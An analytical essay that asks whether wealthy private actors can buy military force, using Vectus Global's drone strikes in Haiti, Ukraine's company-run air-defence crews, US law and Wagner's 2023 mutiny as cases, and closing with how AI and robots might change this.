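In an essay for the magazine UnHerd, Kingston (2025) argues that as machines replace soldiers, power will pass to whoever owns the machines, the factories and the data. One of his examples is Daniel Ek, the founder of Spotify, who chairs the German drone and software maker Helsing. The company had recently raised €600 million at a valuation of €12 billion.

Ek presumably has better access to defence ministers than he did when he worked only in music. But he can't send a Helsing drone to attack anyone, because once the company delivers a drone, the army that bought it decides where it goes.

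Kingston points out that manufacturers can refuse upgrades or disable a weapon remotely, and the speed limits on SpaceX's satellite links showed how much such restrictions can hurt a customer. But they give the manufacturer no power over people who aren't customers.

Kingston mostly describes a future in which people neither fight nor make weapons. He cites 10,000 "fully autonomous" drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024 as a sign of it, but they were probably only AI-enhanced.

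### A company hired to fight in Haiti

Contractors from Vectus Global, a security company run by Blackwater founder and former US Navy SEAL Erik Prince, have flown explosive FPV drones against Haiti's gangs for the country's government since March 2025. Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) puts the number of contractors at almost 200. They work with Haitian police officers in a unit called the Task Force.

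Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, estimates that drones killed 1,243 people and injured 738 in 141 operations between March 2025 and January 2026. The group counted 43 civilian adults and 17 children among the dead, according to Morland (2026), *US officials see closer ties with Trump ally Prince’s security firm*.

Il Post divides the deaths by the number of operations and concludes that each drone killed almost nine people, compared with about one in Ukraine. The figure of nine is probably much too high, because one operation can involve several drones. For example, *Kamikaze Drone Operations* (2025), a report by the Haitian human rights network RNDDH, describes an attack with two drones on a gang leader's birthday party, where children were among the casualties. In *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs*, Paton Walsh and Hu (2026) count more than 2,000 strikes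 by October 2026. Unless the pace rose more than tenfold after January, they must be counting something smaller than an operation, perhaps single drones.

The number of civilian deaths is even less certain. Relatives and gang members told Il Post that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians. BINUH's *Haiti* (2026), a statement from the UN office in the country, reports that explosive drones killed or injured nine people with no gang ties, six of them children, in the second quarter of 2026. The figures may differ partly because of who is counted as a gang member. UNICEF estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of gang members are minors, and gangs recruit many children by force. Global Issues' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026) reports that the UN had heard of no official investigations into the casualties, so better evidence may not come soon.

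The drones were a small part of the cost. A Haitian watchdog group, Fondasyon Je Klere, says the government signed a one-year, $52 million contract with a company reportedly linked to Prince and paid $35.5 million of it in the first eight months. Blaise (2026), in *Haitian PM slammed for signing millions in foreign contracts that ‘undermine sovereignty’*, notes that The Haitian Times had not verified these figures. At $400 each, 2,000 FPV drones would cost $800,000, less than 2 per cent of the contract. Even at ten times that price, they would be about 15 per cent. Much of the rest presumably paid for the contractors and their helicopters.

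Haiti got a working force and seems to have paid less for it than Papua New Guinea agreed to pay Sandline, which was about $70 million in today's money. Cheap drones helped, but so did official permission. The US State Department licensed Vectus to export its services to Haiti, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). Unlike Papua New Guinea's soldiers, who arrested Sandline's contractors, Haiti's police work alongside the contractors there.

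Vectus has had less success in returning territory to the government. Prince had aimed to reopen the road between Port-au-Prince and the northern port of Cap-Haïtien within a year, but after 18 months gangs still had checkpoints on it. The UN said in September 2026 that security operations had helped stop the gangs from expanding in the capital and cleared some areas, including downtown. Meanwhile, the gangs spread into other regions. In the town of Kenscoff, one gang massacred at least 47 residents, apparently to gain leverage over the Task Force.

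Within months, Haiti's government bought the ability to strike, but it still lacked the people to hold ground. A cleric who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that drones had helped the police take a strategic mountain checkpoint near Kenscoff. He doubted that the recent gains would last, because the police and soldiers lacked the strength to stay in the districts they had retaken.

The gangs' behaviour is harder to reconcile with the idea that anyone can buy as much force as they can pay for. Goods crossing the Dominican border help bring gangs $60 million to $70 million, according to the Miami Herald, which is more than the reported price of the Vectus contract. Yet IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports that Human Rights Watch found no evidence that gangs were making significant use of drones. A shortage of money doesn't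 explain this, but the gangs may lack pilots, or rifles may be enough for what they want.

Prince may also want a share of border revenue. He told Reuters' *Trump ally Erik Prince plans to keep personnel in Haiti* (2025) that he had a ten-year deal to fight the gangs and then help restore tax collection. A Haitian official told the Miami Herald that nobody had signed such a contract. Fondasyon Je Klere later described a ten-year border agreement with a different group of companies, which it says has ties to Vectus. The companies would receive 20 per cent of annual customs revenue above $458 million for the first three years and 15 per cent after that.

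By Olson's reasoning, a share of this kind gives a company a reason to keep trade moving, which a fixed fee for fighting does not. It could also make the company hard to dismiss. But Vectus still works for a government, and its power in Haiti depends on that government's consent.

### Ukrainian companies that shoot down drones

Ukraine lets some companies run their own air-defence crews under a government resolution of November 2025. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine's First Private Air Defense Unit Shoots Down Russian Drones in Kharkiv* reports that the scheme is mainly for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply. Firms licensed to guard property, handle explosives or make munitions can also join. The companies pay for the crews, which work under military command as part of the national air-defence system, according to Укрінформ's *Приватна ППО знищила вже майже 90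 повітряних цілей* (2026).

By August 2026, 51 companies had joined but only four had crews on combat duty, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s private air defense has quadrupled since spring*. The other 47 had permission but still had to recruit, train and equip their crews.

The crews have had some success, including against a jet-powered Shahed flying at more than 400 kilometres an hour in April. They destroyed almost 90 targets between the spring and mid-November. That is about 1 per cent of the more than 8,000 drones and missiles that Ukraine's forces as a whole destroyed in October alone, according to Укрінформ's *Сили оборони у жовтні знищили понад 8 тисяч російських дронів і ракет* (2026).

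The ammunition doesn't have to cost much. If the crews used $3,000 interceptor drones that hit half the time, 90 kills would cost $540,000. The hit rate is invented, and some crews may use guns. Wages, training and radar could easily cost more, especially for a crew that waits for weeks between attacks.

In November the government made it easier to share these fixed costs. A company with a crew can now defend other firms under contract, and companies can lend one another weapons if the Air Force agrees. *Підприємствам дозволили захищати від дронів не лише власні об’єкти* (Закон і Бізнес, 2026) lists these changes and a reduction in the minimum age for crew members from 21 to 18, which suggests that people were in short supply. Protection is now easier to buy in small amounts, since a small factory might be able to pay for part of a crew's time instead of raising its own.

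The crew can shoot down a Shahed drone, but it does not give the factory's owner coercive power because its weapons are under military command. An owner who used them to threaten a competitor would presumably lose them and go to prison.

### What the law allows

Much of what Ukraine asks of these companies would be illegal in the United States. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a company that shoots one down over its own factory may be committing a serious crime. A 2018 law also bans flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without the aviation regulator's permission, and fines violators up to $25,000 each time. A billionaire could ignore that fine, but possessing an unregistered bomb can bring up to ten years in prison. Every state also restricts private militias.

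American companies can, however, sell military services abroad with a State Department licence. A company can therefore help a foreign government carry out drone strikes that the company could not legally carry out in the United States. Companies working abroad may receive little supervision. A State Department official told Morland that the US government had no oversight of Vectus's operations in Haiti.

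The strikes may be unlawful even with a licence from Washington. The UN human rights chief said they were likely unlawful, and in *Haiti* Amnesty International describes probable extrajudicial executions and asks the authorities to clarify who operates the drones and under what legal framework.

The best-known private army of recent years was Russian, even though Russia's criminal code bans mercenaries and its law gives private military companies no legal status.

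### Wagner's mutiny

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman who made part of his money from state catering contracts, built the Wagner group into an army because the Russian government found it useful. In early 2023 American officials estimated that Wagner had 50,000 fighters in Ukraine, about 40,000 of them recruited from prisons. President Putin later said the state had spent 86 billion roubles, or about $1 billion, on Wagner's wages and bonuses in the year to May 2023. The Russian military supplied much of its ammunition and heavy equipment.

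In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered formations like Wagner to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence. On the night of 23 June his men began a mutiny. They took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don almost without a fight, and a column drove to within a few hundred kilometres of Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft. Few regular soldiers either resisted or joined them.

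Prigozhin called off the march within a day, after the president of Belarus helped arrange a deal. By mid-July the defence ministry said it had collected more than 2,000 pieces of Wagner's equipment, including tanks. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months after the mutiny.

For a day during Wagner's mutiny, the Russian state could not arrest Prigozhin, whom its president had publicly accused of treason. It could not seize Wagner's weapons by force either, because too few soldiers were willing to fight. Yet Prigozhin depended on the state he was rebelling against for the wages, shells and bases he needed to keep an army of that size going.

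Drones played little part in this. With more drones, Prigozhin might have needed fewer men, but he would still have needed a base and a supplier.

### What $1 billion could buy

The table shows what $1 billion would buy at the prices in these cases. The guards' pay is an assumption.

| Purchase | Price | What $1 billion buys |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drones without crews | $400 each | 2.5 million drones |
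| Armed guards | $100,000 a year each | 1,000 guards for 10 years |
| A force like Vectus's in Haiti | $52 million a year | 19 years |
| Wagner's wages and bonuses | about $1 billion a year | one year |

In a strong state, companies and rich individuals can legally hire guards but not a strike force. Guards can protect a house or a mine, but if they start threatening people, the police can arrest them. Anyone who wanted a strike force would have to build it in secret, and any employee could report it. If each employee had a 1 per cent chance of going to the police in a given year, independently of the others, a force of 200 would have a 13 per cent chance of getting through the year without an informer.

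Using the force would make it even harder to hide. A saboteur can try to stay anonymous, but someone who wants obedience has to tell the victim what to do, and the victim can tell the police. The state can also freeze shares and bank accounts, so a billionaire who keeps their wealth there is in this respect easier to stop than a gang with cash and rifles.

Inside a strong state, therefore, once a rich person has hired guards, more money buys him better guards and lawyers but little more usable force until he has enough to resist the state itself. That would take far more than $1 billion. Ukraine set aside $63 billion for defence in 2025 and still needed foreign help to hold off a stronger state.

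A weak state might be unable to arrest a rich individual with a drone force, and $1 billion would buy a lot there. He would still need a place to land aircraft and bring in parts, which usually requires the consent of the government or whoever controls the port. His home country could prosecute him or freeze his assets, unless it approved of his actions. Like Haiti's government, he would also need people to hold whatever ground his drones cleared.

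The greatest danger to a rich person who raises an army might be his own commanders. In a country without working courts, a commander who has captured a gold mine for an absent owner can keep it. The owner can stop the wages, but the commander may be able to pay his soldiers with income from the mine. For most rich people with business in such a place, paying the group that already controls it is cheaper and safer than raising an army, which may be a large part of why so few of them have tried.

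### Whether AI has changed private power

So far, AI has done little to help private actors command their own forces. According to Il Post, pilots steer the drones in Haiti all the way to the target. Cheap electronics and experienced contractors are enough to explain what Vectus can do. In Ukraine, better guidance software could help a company's crew hit more Shaheds, but the crew would still answer to the military. AI has done more for people like Ek, whose companies sell AI to armies.

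The change could be much larger if a private force needed very few people. If each member had the same 1 per cent chance of informing in a given year, a force of 20 would have an 82 per cent chance of having no informer that year, compared with 13 per cent for a force of 200. There would also be fewer commanders who could seize the mine for themselves. Robots that obeyed orders could also hold ground, which FPV drones can't do.

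Cost may not be the main obstacle to buying a robot force. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1. Running a thousand robots around the clock would cost about $158 million a year at $18 an hour and about $9 million at $1. A billionaire could afford either, but robots can't yet do a guard's whole job, let alone a soldier's. Their maker would also know who had bought a thousand of them and might be able to switch them off.

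A fall in the number of people behind each strike would be a useful sign of change. By late 2026 Vectus's 200 or so contractors had taken part in about ten strikes per person over 19 months, far fewer than a single Ukrainian drone team can fly in that time. Most of them probably had jobs other than flying drones. If a company managed the same campaign with 20 people, including the guards, mechanics and helicopter crews, software would have started to replace the people private force still depends on.
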